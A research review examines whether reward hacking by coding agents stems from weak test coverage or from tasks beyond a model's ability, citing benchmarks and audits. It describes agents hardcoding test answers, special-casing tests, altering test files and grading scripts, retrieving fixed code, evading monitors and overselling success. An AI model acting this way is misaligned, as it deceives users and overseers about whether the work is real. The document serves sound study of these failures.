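# Task Difficulty, Model Capability and Test Coverage as Causes of Reward Hacking in Coding Agents

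## What reward hacking is, and the two explanations for it

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used to judge a task without achieving the task's purpose. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards for good ones. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a boat in a racing game that spun in circles picking up power-ups instead of following the track. Researchers now also apply the term to coding agents, which are language models with access to files and a command line that write and repair software with little supervision.

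A coding agent reads a specification, which describes what the program should do, then repeatedly edits the code, runs automated tests and looks at what failed, until everything passes or its budget runs out. The tests it can run while working are called visible tests. In the benchmark from *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), which is built from programming-contest problems, the agent's folder holds four files: the problem statement, a solution template, a list of test cases, and a script that runs the solution on them. The agent can read, change and run all four. Gabor and colleagues also withheld 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten. Tests like these, which cover the same requirements but which the agent never sees, are called held-out tests.

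People use passing tests as a proxy for success because reading code is slow. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents already write more code than any developer can review, which leaves the test suite as the main form of oversight. Benchmarks rank models by how often the tests pass. Developers often use the same signal as the reward in RL post-training, which is reinforcement learning on a language model that has already had its general training.

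### The proxy and the objective

The score that the agent can raise is the proxy reward, and what the user wants is the true objective. Skalse and colleagues made the relation between them precise. Let π and π′ be two policies, that is, two ways of behaving, and let J₁ and J₂ be the expected total reward of a policy under two different reward functions. The pair of reward functions is hackable if some π and π′ exist for which

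J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Moving from π to π′ raises the proxy J₁ but lowers the true objective J₂. The paper's example is a cleaning robot in a house of three rooms, all equally worth cleaning. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, no plan scores higher than another while being worse for the owner. If it rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone outscores cleaning the other two rooms, although it is worse for the owner, so the proxy and true objective are a hackable pair. A proxy can therefore leave something out and still be safe to optimise, but leaving out slightly more can make it hackable.

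For code, Zhao and colleagues use the share of visible tests a program passes as the proxy and the share of held-out tests it passes to represent the true objective. The difference is the pass-rate gap, Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

The two differ in this invented example. The specification requires the median of a list of numbers, which is the middle value if the list has an odd length and the average of the two middle values if it has an even length.

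```python
def median(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]

assert median([7]) == 7
assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
assert median([9, 4, 4, 8, 1]) == 4
```

The function is wrong for most lists of even length, but it passes all three tests because none of them uses such a list. Suppose the held-out tests contain four longer lists, two of odd length and two of even length, and the two middle values differ in each even-length list. This function can be compared with two other programs. One is just a table of the three test inputs and their answers. The other computes medians correctly but crashes on a list with a single entry.

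| Program | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the middle entry | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| Table of three answers | 3 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 1.00 |
| General, crashes on one entry | 2 of 3 | 4 of 4 | −0.33 |

The table of answers scores higher than the general program on the proxy but is useless as a median function, which meets the condition in the definition.

Nearly all pairs of reward functions are hackable in this sense. Skalse and colleagues proved that if policies may include any amount of random choice, two reward functions are unhackable only when one of them is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that this standard is too restrictive and that hacking should count only when the true reward drops below a set level. For coding agents, the theorem shows that a worse program with a better score nearly always exists, but only experiments can show whether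 an agent will write that program, and how often.

### Three behaviours with one name

A loophole is any feature of a task or its grading that lets an agent score without doing the work. Some agents find one and use it deliberately. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) describes a search through old evaluation logs at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST. The logs included runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source libraries. In two of 498 tasks, CAISI found that OpenAI's o3 had fetched a later version of the library, with the bug already fixed, and worked from that.

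In special-casing, the agent does write a program, but the program handles the test inputs separately instead of solving the problem. The program with the table of medians does nothing else. CAISI found that o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, passed five of the 498 tasks by adding logic for the test cases or by removing checks from the code.

Honest but partial work can also pass the tests. The function that takes the middle entry could be an ordinary oversight, since its three lines don't show whether its author knew that lists of even length need different handling. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) suggests how common such work is. METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 patches by AI agents. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that had actually been merged. After adjusting for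 this inconsistency, METR found that roughly half of the agents' test-passing patches would not have been merged. The maintainers rejected some patches for style and others because they did not resolve the issue or broke other code. METR did not present these as cheating, and noted that the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after comments.

The measured rate of reward hacking depends heavily on how it is defined. On the 145 EvilGenie problems with sound tests, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, hardcoded test answers in 2.1% of cases when running Claude Sonnet 4. In another 20.7% it submitted what Gabor and colleagues call a heuristic solution, such as a program that solves small inputs by brute force and returns a fixed value for large ones. They class such programs as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking, and acknowledge that some people might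 consider them a "best effort". Claude's rate is therefore about 2% without heuristic solutions and about 23% with them. Actions that look like tampering may also not be reward hacking. Google's Gemini CLI deleted the test script in six runs, but its solution was correct every time, and Gabor and colleagues attribute the deletions to a trained habit of tidying up.

The agent's motive doesn't matter to someone who only wants a valid benchmark. NIST's *Background* to the CAISI work treats any solution that violates the evaluator's intent as spoiling the measurement, whatever the model understood or should have understood. Motive matters more for explaining the behaviour. An agent that believes its program is right has not turned to a loophole, and agents make more honest mistakes on harder tasks anyway. The pass-rate gap mixes all three behaviours. The exploit rate, the share of runs in which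 an observer sees the agent using a loophole, excludes honest mistakes but depends on someone noticing the exploit. When Zhao and colleagues inspected programs by hand, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. Much more of the gap came from missed edge cases or from features that worked individually but failed in combination.

EvilGenie is designed to make cheating easy, so its rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), which the research organisation Transluce published in August 2026, is a better guide. It covers 8,600 real sessions, some from Transluce's own engineering work and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions by open-source developers. A language model used a written rubric to check each transcript for two behaviours. Overselling success means leading the user to think the work is more complete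 or better verified than the transcript supports. Monitor evasion means weakening or skipping a check on the agent's own work without the user's permission.

Severe monitor evasion occurred in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. "Severe" required either flagrant conduct or serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live. Including milder cases raises the rates to 14.7% for evasion and 34.7% for overselling. Transluce found almost no severe cases in its own sessions, and a single SWE-chat user accounted for nearly half of the severe evasion, so the 2% figures could easily be different in another sample. They also measure something slightly different from reward hacking. Evasion includes deleting a failing test, but also skipping a mandatory code review, even if the agent openly says it did so. The rubric does not list hardcoded answers inside the program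 itself.

### Three flaws in the grading

Test coverage here means how much of the behaviour required by the specification the tests check. The median tests have low coverage because they include no lists of even length. The remedy for low coverage is to add tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit from July 2026, looked for low coverage in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with 731 public tasks. Experienced engineers named it as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while a pipeline of AI investigators with a human reviewer did so in 4.1%.

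Other tests reject correct programs. An earlier audit, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), examined 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently and found material faults in the tests or the problem description of 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function by a name that the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Adding more tests of this sort would make the problem worse. In the extreme case, called an impossible task, the tests contradict the specification and no honest solution passes. Any agent that passes such a task has done something other than what the specification required.

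The remaining flaw is that the agent can sometimes reach the grader or the answer. In EvilGenie, the agent can overwrite the test script. CAISI discovered that it had left the secret answer to a security challenge in a configuration file, where agents found it. Fixing this flaw requires hardening, which means protecting files, graders and answers, rather than adding more tests. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI saw several models try to alter the test files, o4-mini most often, but none of them gained anything because the scoring system restores the original files before it grades.

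### Two claims about the cause

Many people first attribute reward hacking to weak tests. This coverage explanation holds that an agent optimises whatever the tests measure, so it writes wrong programs where the tests fail to distinguish them from correct ones. It predicts that, for the same model and task, fuller visible tests should reduce hacking, whether the task is easy or hard. Making the task harder should not by itself increase hacking, provided the tests check the same share of the required behaviour.

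The rival explanation, mismatch, is that agents exploit loopholes mainly when they can't solve the task honestly, or could do so only with great effort. The honest solve rate is the probability that a given model completes a given task when no loophole is available, and a low rate means the task is too hard for the model. If this explanation is right, then under the same tests, hacking should increase when the task is harder or the model is weaker. Fuller tests should do little to reduce hacking on a task the model can't do, as long as some loophole stays open. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested the prediction about difficulty in games, and the hack rate rose with difficulty for most models. Zhao and colleagues raised nearly the same question about code when they asked whether richer visible tests would shrink the gap.

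Both explanations require a loophole. If the tests were complete, correct and out of the agent's reach, the agent would simply fail a task it could not do, however far the task exceeded its ability. But a loophole alone does not produce a hack, since many agents solve problems properly even when they could edit the test file. The dispute is over why the rate of hacking varies among tasks that have loopholes. Both explanations could be partly right, with fuller tests helping on some tasks and not on others. Training is another possible cause, because a model rewarded for gaming tests may keep doing so whatever the task.

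Money should go into writing tests if poor coverage causes reward hacking, but it might be better spent on matching tasks to models that can do them if mismatch is the cause. Existing results are hard to interpret because harder tasks tend to have lower coverage. In SpecBench, the short tasks have 53 visible tests on average and the long ones 54, yet the reference programs for the long tasks are about nine times the size. The long tasks are therefore harder and very probably less thoroughly tested, so both explanations would predict a gap that widens with program size.

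## How incomplete tests reward wrong programs

If every test in a suite is correct, the programs that pass include all the correct ones, plus any wrong ones whose mistakes the tests never trigger. This is why the function that takes the middle entry passes the median tests. A fourth test, requiring that the median of 1, 2, 3 and 10 be 2.5, would reject it without rejecting any correct program.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, state the same relation in terms of behaviour. Let B(T) be the behaviour that the tests check, B(P) the behaviour that the task description requires, and B(G) the behaviour of the reference solution, a program known to be correct. Then

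B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G).

The reference solution does everything the description requires and also some things it doesn't, such as wording an error message in a particular way. A program that passes the tests can be wrong only in behaviour that is in B(P), which the description requires, but not in B(T), which the tests check. Adding tests shrinks this region. The formula assumes that the tests require nothing beyond the description, but in real benchmarks they often do.

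### How an agent ends up with a wrong program

An agent can end up with a wrong program that passes without looking for gaps in the tests. Suppose each draft it writes is correct with probability p, is wrong but passes with probability q, and otherwise fails. The agent writes independent drafts until one passes or it has written N of them. The probability that it finishes with a wrong program that passes is

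q / (p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N].

Suppose each draft has probability p = 0.30 of being correct and q = 0.05 of being wrong but passing the tests, and the agent submits the first draft that passes. The probability that it submits a wrong program is then 5% with one draft and 14% with up to ten. If better tests cut q to 0.01, the probability with up to ten drafts falls to 3%, as the coverage explanation predicts. Task difficulty also affects this probability. On a harder task with p = 0.05 and q still 0.05, it is 33% with up to ten drafts, although the tests are no weaker and the agent has not cheated. A rise in wrong passes on hard tasks is therefore not enough to show that agents turn to loopholes when they are stuck.

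Real agents revise one program instead of writing independent drafts, and the software around them often keeps whichever version scores highest. Zhao and colleagues describe a SpecBench run in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had to write a C compiler under AIDE, a search program that branches out from the best-scoring version so far. One version was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE instead kept a 2,900-line table of the visible test programs and their outputs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the held-out ones.

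A longer search gives the agent more chances to find such a version. In an earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues reprint in their appendix, agents tried to speed up 43 pieces of GPU code. The agents saw only the speed of each piece in isolation, while the researchers also measured the speed of a whole training job that used it. The share of tasks where the code ran faster in isolation but the training job did not rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. On SpecBench itself, the typical gap widened late in the search for some agents and strategies and stayed flatter for others, but it never closed.

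### Attacking the tests on purpose

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often a wrong program can pass a task's tests. In the paper's first version, from June, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote patches (sets of code changes) meant to pass the tests without properly fixing the bug, and the benchmark's own software ran the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, the model had three rounds and could learn from its earlier failures. On 14 of the 49 tasks (about 28.5%), a patch that Rajan counted as wrong passed the tests. On R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks also taken from open-source projects, the model had one attempt at each of 20 tasks. Sixteen tasks gave a usable result, and on four of those (25%) a wrong patch passed.

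Rajan then looked at 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Among tasks that human developers had rated equally difficult, the models passed flagged tasks 14.14 percentage points more often than unflagged ones, and the difference was in that direction for 123 of the 134 submissions. This looked like strong evidence that weak tests let wrong programs pass.

Rajan had withdrawn most of this by the latest version, from November. Running the patches alongside the reference fixes showed that the attacker had passed three of the 14 tasks only by writing the correct fix, which cut the rate to 22.4%. Only 8.2% of the tasks accepted a patch that failed on an input described in the bug report. The R2E-Gym count is now a range, two to four of the 16, because only descriptions of those patches survive. But a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, raised the SWE-bench rate to 57.8% when it could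 see 30 lines of the reference fix, and to 32.0% when it could not.

The 14-point gap was not robust. Flagging tasks at random produced a gap that large 8% of the time, and removing the three mistaken flags reduced the gap to 7.6 points. The agreement among 123 models adds little evidence, because they all attempted the same 49 tasks. If the flagged tasks happen to be easy, nearly every model will do better on them.

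The flagged tasks were probably easy. To get a wrong patch past the tests, the attacker must find the right part of the library and make the failing tests pass, which is much of the work of a real fix. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5.5 could get a patch to pass, right or wrong, on 32 tasks, and it hacked 28 of them. Models did 28.6 points better on those 28 than on other tasks of the same rated difficulty, but flagging all 32 gave nearly the same gap, 27.1 points. Tasks that are easy for the attacker are more likely to be flagged and are also easier for the models, so models would do better on flagged tasks even if weak tests contributed nothing. The human difficulty ratings were too coarse to remove this effect. When Rajan controlled for whether the attacker could pass the task, the flags from a single run were not distinguishable from random ones (p = 0.09). Pooling three runs did leave a detectable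 effect (p = 0.014), which Rajan describes as modest. However, the attacker hacked 35 of the 39 tasks that it could pass in any run, which leaves only four for comparison.

The same problem makes hard tasks look well tested. An attacker may fail because the tests are thorough or because the task is too hard for it. The rate on these 49 tasks more than doubled when a stronger attacker faced the same tests.

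### Wrong programs that pass in practice

Changing only the tests while keeping the tasks fixed isolates coverage better. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Chuyifei Zhang, 2026) did this with MBPP, a set of short Python problems. Each problem comes with about three tests, and another project had generated about 105 more per problem. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct. Zhang defined a problem's leakiness as the share of programs that failed the extra tests, among those that passed the original ones.

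Leakiness predicted where doubtful programs would be rewarded once the model trained on the original tests. On leaky problems, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. The rank correlation was 0.80, and 0.79 after Zhang controlled for difficulty. A strong correlation was expected, because the same two sets of tests define both quantities. But controlling for difficulty would have weakened it if difficulty had been the real cause, just as it narrowed the gap between flagged and unflagged tasks on SWE-bench.

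A correct program can fail an extra test. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests and confirmed errors in 47.6% of them. Other failures came from faulty extra tests, inputs that the problem did not allow, or time limits. The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward than the extra tests, yet the model trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower on new problems than the model trained on the extra tests. The untrained model had already made the same kinds of error, so training on the original tests seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without introducing new ones. These were small models trained for 400 steps, and longer training could produce different results.

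Larger models also pass tests with wrong programs. Yao and colleagues audited 4,487 passing runs on five benchmarks by models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6. For each run, an AI auditor wrote new tests from the task description, kept those that the reference solution passed, and ran them on the agent's program. A second AI reviewer removed tests that required anything the description did not. In 34.4% of the runs, the program failed at least one valid test. The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified but 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose makers wrote the tests by hand to avoid this problem.

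Rajan got a very different result on version 1.1 of DeepSWE, after excluding tasks whose tests had already needed fixing. Of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models, 542 (40%) behaved differently from the reference solution on something the instructions stated. A strict review confirmed only 12 as wrong, or 0.9% of all passing patches. The two audits may therefore roughly agree on how often programs differ from the reference, and disagree mainly about which differences count as errors. Both audits relied on AI models to decide which differences were errors, so the true error rate is uncertain.

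Some wrong fixes that pass their tests end up in training data. Rajan confirmed 324 wrong fixes among 5,016 rewarded attempts in SWE-smith, a public dataset for training coding agents. A check of an Nvidia dataset found nine wrong fixes among 384 rewarded attempts. In two of the nine, the tests covered only unrelated work that the original developers had included in the same change, so a patch could ignore the reported bug and still receive full reward.

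### A compiler tested only on valid programs

A C compiler written by Claude is the clearest case of incomplete test coverage causing a gap between visible and held-out test scores. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes how 16 agents at Anthropic wrote it over nearly 2,000 sessions. According to Zhao and colleagues, the agents developed it against the GCC torture suite, a set of more than 900 C programs used to test compilers. Zhao and colleagues then ran the finished compiler on SpecBench's compiler task, which had played no part in its development. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests (45 of 46) and 83.3% of the held-out tests (249 of 299), a gap of 14.5 points.

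Nearly all of the lost points came from 61 held-out tests that contain invalid C, which a compiler should reject. The agents' compiler accepted a `break` statement outside any loop, two variables with the same name in the same scope, and a function call with too many arguments. It passed more than 97% of the tests on valid programs that combine several features. The torture suite checks that valid programs run correctly but not that invalid ones produce an error, so accepting invalid programs did not lower the agents' score.

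The compiler's failures are concentrated in the one area that the development tests left out. A mismatch between task difficulty and model capability is a poor explanation, because that area is not the hardest part of writing a compiler. A model that can write a compiler capable of building the Linux kernel can presumably also make it check for a stray `break`. There is also no sign of cheating.

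The gap is probably larger than 14.5 points, because 150 of the 299 held-out tests come from the torture suite itself. If the compiler passes all of those, as Zhao and colleagues report, it passed only 99 of the other 149, or 66%. (InfoQ (2026) reports 99% on the torture suite, which would barely change this figure.) Zhao and colleagues also describe continuous human supervision and conclude that even careful guidance leaves a gap, whereas Carlini says the agents worked without active human intervention. This disagreement weakens the conclusion about supervision but not the one about coverage. Repeating the project with invalid programs added to the development suite would test the conclusion about coverage directly. Zhao and colleagues did not do this, although they gave other agents fuller tests, with mixed results.

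### What more tests cannot fix

Tests are much easier to write for known mistakes than for ones nobody has seen. For 290 of the 324 wrong fixes in SWE-smith, Rajan obtained a test that the reference solution passes and the wrong fix fails. Yao and colleagues tried writing tests before looking at any agent's work. An existing tool for strengthening test suites caught 9.9% of the runs that their full audit had rejected, and their own advance tests caught 13.4%. Auditing up to three rounds of submissions per task and reusing the resulting tests on all the other submissions caught 72.4%. All three methods were imprecise, as about half of the runs they rejected had passed the full audit.

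New tests can also be wrong. When Rajan had a model write tests to repair weak tasks, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed on the reference solution. No set of visible tests, however large, can rule out a program that looks up its answers in a table, because the agent can add a row for each new test.

Other requirements are hard to test. In August 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects without showing it the tests. The agent's work passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 submissions, four of which had passed, and judged that none could be merged without changes. Only one of the four passing submissions lacked core functionality, which fuller tests should catch. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. Passing submissions needed an estimated 26 minutes of further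 work on average, compared with the 1.3 hours the original developers had spent on a typical task.

Four submissions are too few to give reliable proportions. Still, the agent could not have fitted its code to tests it never saw, so the gap between passing the tests and being mergeable came from what the tests did not measure. Better models may not close this gap right away. In its larger study the following year, METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core faults in its passing patches.

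Adding tests does not catch copied answers or altered graders. A copied fix is usually a correct program, so it passes any number of correct tests, including held-out ones, and its pass-rate gap is zero. An agent that can alter the grader can get past new tests the same way it got past the old ones. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, therefore treats these cases separately from passes that result from thin or mismatched tests. To reduce passes of that kind, the team had an AI judge remove training tasks with unclear instructions or tests that did not match the instructions. For copied answers and altered graders, it reviewed what its agents had done during each run. The table gives the share of runs that showed each behaviour and how often those runs passed.

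| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 60.0% |
| Retrieving a finished solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up the fix outside the task | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Fitting the program to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Altering the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Altering the grading scripts | 8.3% | 41.5% |

The team had already hardened these tasks, for instance by deleting later changes from the project's history. It takes the low pass rates of runs that altered tests or grading scripts as a sign that hardening had removed much of the advantage of doing so. Task difficulty could also explain the low pass rates, because if agents interfere with the grading mostly when they are stuck, those runs will seldom pass even if the interference sometimes works.

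Runs that retrieved a finished solution still earned reward, so the team added a monitor that lowers the reward during training when a run shows signs of such shortcuts. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, the share of runs that passed but triggered the monitor fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share that passed without triggering it rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The 60.5% figure may be too high, because the same monitor sets the penalty and determines which passes count as clean, so passes that used shortcuts it missed are counted as clean.

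## What changed when agents were given fuller tests

Zhao and colleagues tested the coverage explanation directly by giving agents fuller visible tests for the same tasks and measuring the pass-rate gap again. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task, rose by 25 points on a C compiler, and hardly changed on several other tasks. SpecBench's gap can grow or shrink even if no agent cheats, so interpreting these results requires some knowledge of how the benchmark works.

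### Tests of single features and of combinations

SpecBench has 30 tasks. In each, the agent must write a complete program, starting from a specification and some code with empty functions. The reference programs range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. On average, a task has 59 visible tests, which each cover one feature, and 93 held-out tests, which combine features.

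In the database task, the program must answer SQL queries, which can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups. The visible tests check these operations one at a time, while a held-out test might require all of them in a single query. The held-out tests add no new requirements, because according to the specification users will combine features in this way, and the reference program passes both sets of tests. A positive gap can also include honest mistakes, so Zhao and colleagues go too far in concluding that it "reflects the agent gaming the proxy".

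The study covers about 2,000 runs with three agents. Codex ran GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code ran Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode, an open-source agent, ran several models from the DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax families. A search program repeatedly prompted each agent to improve its code. Besides AIDE, Zhao and colleagues tried two simpler search strategies. Linear keeps revising a single version and submits the last one. Autoresearch also revises one version at a time but submits the version that scored best on the visible tests.

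Visible scores were close to perfect in most settings, but held-out scores were much lower. For Claude Code, the gap between the two was 43 to 48 points under all three strategies. No strategy was consistently safer, because Codex got its best held-out score with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, whereas OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE.

In the most extreme failure that Zhao and colleagues describe, AIDE chose a table of memorised outputs over a genuine compiler. A more typical failure came from the database task, where one program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. It had separate code for joining and for grouping, and the grouping code could not find the columns that a join had added. Zhao and colleagues do not regard this failure as deliberate.

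### Three levels of coverage

The coverage experiment compared three sets of visible tests. The first was the standard set of single-feature tests. The second added tests that combine features, and the third, called full coverage, added combined tests about as difficult as the held-out ones. The held-out tests stayed the same throughout.

The database gap fell to 9 points once the agent could see combined tests. Zhao and colleagues think the compiler gap rose because the larger set of tests placed conflicting requirements on tightly connected code. On the tasks where little changed, they suspect the combinations were hard to implement. Overall, they think fuller tests help when the agent is capable but lacks the signal, and can backfire when the combinations are hard to implement correctly.

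If this is correct, the coverage explanation holds for the database and mismatch matters more for the compiler. But Zhao and colleagues did not measure the agent's ability separately. They infer it from whether fuller tests helped. The database counts as within the agent's ability because they did, and other tasks count as too hard because they did not, so almost any mixture of results would fit the explanation. Program size doesn't show that the compiler was too hard and the database wasn't, since the reference database has 30,000 lines and the reference compiler 50,000, and both are among the eight longest tasks. Measuring the honest solve rate for each task beforehand would have made the explanation testable.

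The figures are also imprecise. The database task has only 11 held-out tests, worth about 9 points each, so a fall of 26 points amounts to about three tests. The compiler task has 299, but its results vary widely from run to run. Under AIDE, its gaps ranged from 0 to 99 points, with a median of 55. Zhao and colleagues do not report which agent they used in the coverage experiment or how many runs they made for each set of tests. With only a few runs, a 25-point change on the compiler task could easily be due to chance.

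### A gap with no cheating

Suppose an agent does its honest best, and each feature it writes works with probability p, independently of the others. A visible test needs one feature and passes with probability p. A held-out test needs k features at once and passes with probability p^k. The expected gap is then

Δ = p − p^k.

If each feature works with probability 0.97 and a held-out test needs five features to work, the visible pass rate is 97% and the held-out pass rate is 86%, a gap of about 11 points. If the probability is 0.90, the gap is about 31 points.

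| Probability that a feature works | Gap, 2 features per held-out test | Gap, 5 features | Gap, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 3 points | 11 points | 23 points |
| 0.90 | 9 points | 31 points | 55 points |

The weaker agent has a much larger gap, although neither agent has cheated. The gap eventually shrinks as agents get weaker still, because an agent that gets nothing working fails both sets of tests and has no gap. With five features per held-out test, the gap peaks at about 53 points, when each feature works two-thirds of the time. A small gap is therefore not by itself a sign of good work, and some of the SpecBench compilers with a gap of zero did not work at all.

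This formula is too simple for SpecBench, where gaps of more than 40 points occur even when visible scores are nearly perfect. It leaves out failures in how features work together, such as joining and grouping. Five features form ten pairs. If each feature works with probability 0.97 and each pair works together with probability 0.95, a held-out test that uses all five passes about 51% of the time, and the gap is about 46 points. These probabilities are invented, but they show that an honest agent with modest error rates could produce gaps as large as Claude Code's. In practice, mistakes tend to occur together, which would make the gap smaller than if they were independent.

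The same arithmetic affects the coverage experiment. If half of the visible tests combined five features, as the held-out ones do, the agent whose features work with probability 0.90 would pass about 75% of the visible tests instead of 90%. The gap would halve from 31 points to 15, although the program would be the same. If all the visible tests combined five features, the gap would disappear.

The fall in the gap on the database task could therefore reflect a better program, a lower visible score, or both. Zhao and colleagues report only the gap for each set of tests, not the two pass rates behind it. Harder visible tests can narrow the gap by lowering the visible score, but they can't widen it that way. If the rise on the compiler task was not chance, the agent probably fitted its code to the new visible tests without making the compiler work more generally.

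Honest work also produces gaps outside SpecBench. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) checked patches for 449 real bugs against AI-written tests that had not yet been used to write or refine the patches, so the agents could not have been gaming those tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed the AI-written tests on 229 bugs, but 50 of the 229 (21.8%) failed the projects' own tests. For GPT-4o, the rate was 33.0%. Weak AI-written tests must account for some of the gap, as the study acknowledges, so these rates do not measure the agents' mistakes alone.

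Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, criticises SpecBench for counting the whole gap as reward hacking, and gives three scripted examples from a record-keeping task. An agent must match six orders to their delivery records, and its visible score is the share of the orders on its list that it has marked complete. In the first example, it processes all six orders but gets three wrong. In the second, it processes three and marks all six complete. In the third, it processes three and deletes the other three from its list. The visible score is 100% and the true score is 50% in every example, so the gap is the same even though the first is an honest failure and the other two are exploits.

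A causal test can distinguish reward hacking from honest failure. Kezendirane undoes the suspicious action and recalculates the visible score. Unmarking the unprocessed orders or restoring the deleted ones lowers the score to 50%, while the honest failure keeps its 100%. A similar check for code would remove the table of memorised answers and rerun the visible tests. Gabor and colleagues also found that, on their programming-contest problems, adding held-out tests only minimally improved the detection of reward hacking by an AI judge, which was highly effective in clear cases.

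### Larger programs and weaker models

The gap grew with the length of the reference program. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the 90th percentile of the gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length (28 in the paper's abstract). The worst-case gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines. Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

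Zhao and colleagues attribute this trend less to the difficulty of individual parts than to the interactions between them, which multiply much faster than the visible tests do. A simple calculation supports this explanation. If each feature an agent writes works with probability 0.97, the gap is 11 points when a test needs five features and 23 points when it needs ten, even though the agent is equally good at writing each feature. But this doesn't show whether coverage or mismatch causes the trend, because the longer tasks are both harder and less thoroughly tested.

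The gap between visible and held-out test scores was smaller for more capable models. Zhao and colleagues measured capability by score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school and university subjects. Visible scores were nearly the same for all the models, but the weaker models did much worse on the held-out tests. Zhao and colleagues also sorted the finished programs by type of failure. The weaker models produced fewer genuine solutions and more programs whose features worked only in isolation.

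Larger gaps among weaker models are what mismatch predicts, but inability alone would also produce them, and Zhao and colleagues classify few programs from any model as deliberate exploits. A higher exploit rate among weaker models, counted separately from their mistakes, would be better evidence. MMLU is also only a rough measure of programming ability, and the models did not all run in the same agent, so some of the trend could come from the agent software. Claude Code had large gaps despite using a strong model.

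Longer searches did not close the gap either, and for Codex and Claude Code it grew late in the search. Self-review had mixed effects in the team's earlier study of code optimisation. In one condition, the agent checked its history for signs of gaming each time it reached a new best score. On GPU code, this reduced the share of tasks with a visible improvement but no real one from 78.5% to 59.1%. On ten scheduling, packing and similar problems, it raised the share from 44.1% to 64.8%.

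### Telling agents what they got wrong

The database result suggests that agents sometimes fail because they get no sign that they have made a mistake. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested this on longer tasks. They built 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. The agent received each request in a new conversation and had to build on the code it had left from the previous request. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, but the agent never saw the results.

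The ten agents completed 95% of requests on average when they worked on them one at a time, but only 51% of the chains, because small failure rates compounded. If each request had an independent 95% chance of success, twenty in a row would succeed 36% of the time. That is close to the 39% of chains in which every request passed at its own step and no working test later broke. The 51% is higher because it is based only on the final state of the code, and agents repaired some of their earlier mistakes. Since the agents never saw the hidden tests, the low completion rate is poor evidence of gaming.

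Cuadron and Gupta then varied how much the agents learned about a failure. When agents learned only that verification had failed, and had one chance to repair their work, they fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes. Naming the failing test raised this to between a quarter and a half. The remaining mistakes could have been beyond the agents' ability or needed a second attempt.

Sending the short message after every failed request raised the average completion rate from 51% to 59%, but it also increased the share of chains in which a working test broke, by 3 to 9 percentage points depending on the model. The same might have happened with the compiler if repairs made to satisfy one test damaged other behaviour. These results concern honest mistakes and do not show whether the same feedback would discourage an agent from using a loophole.

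### Agents with and without the acceptance tests

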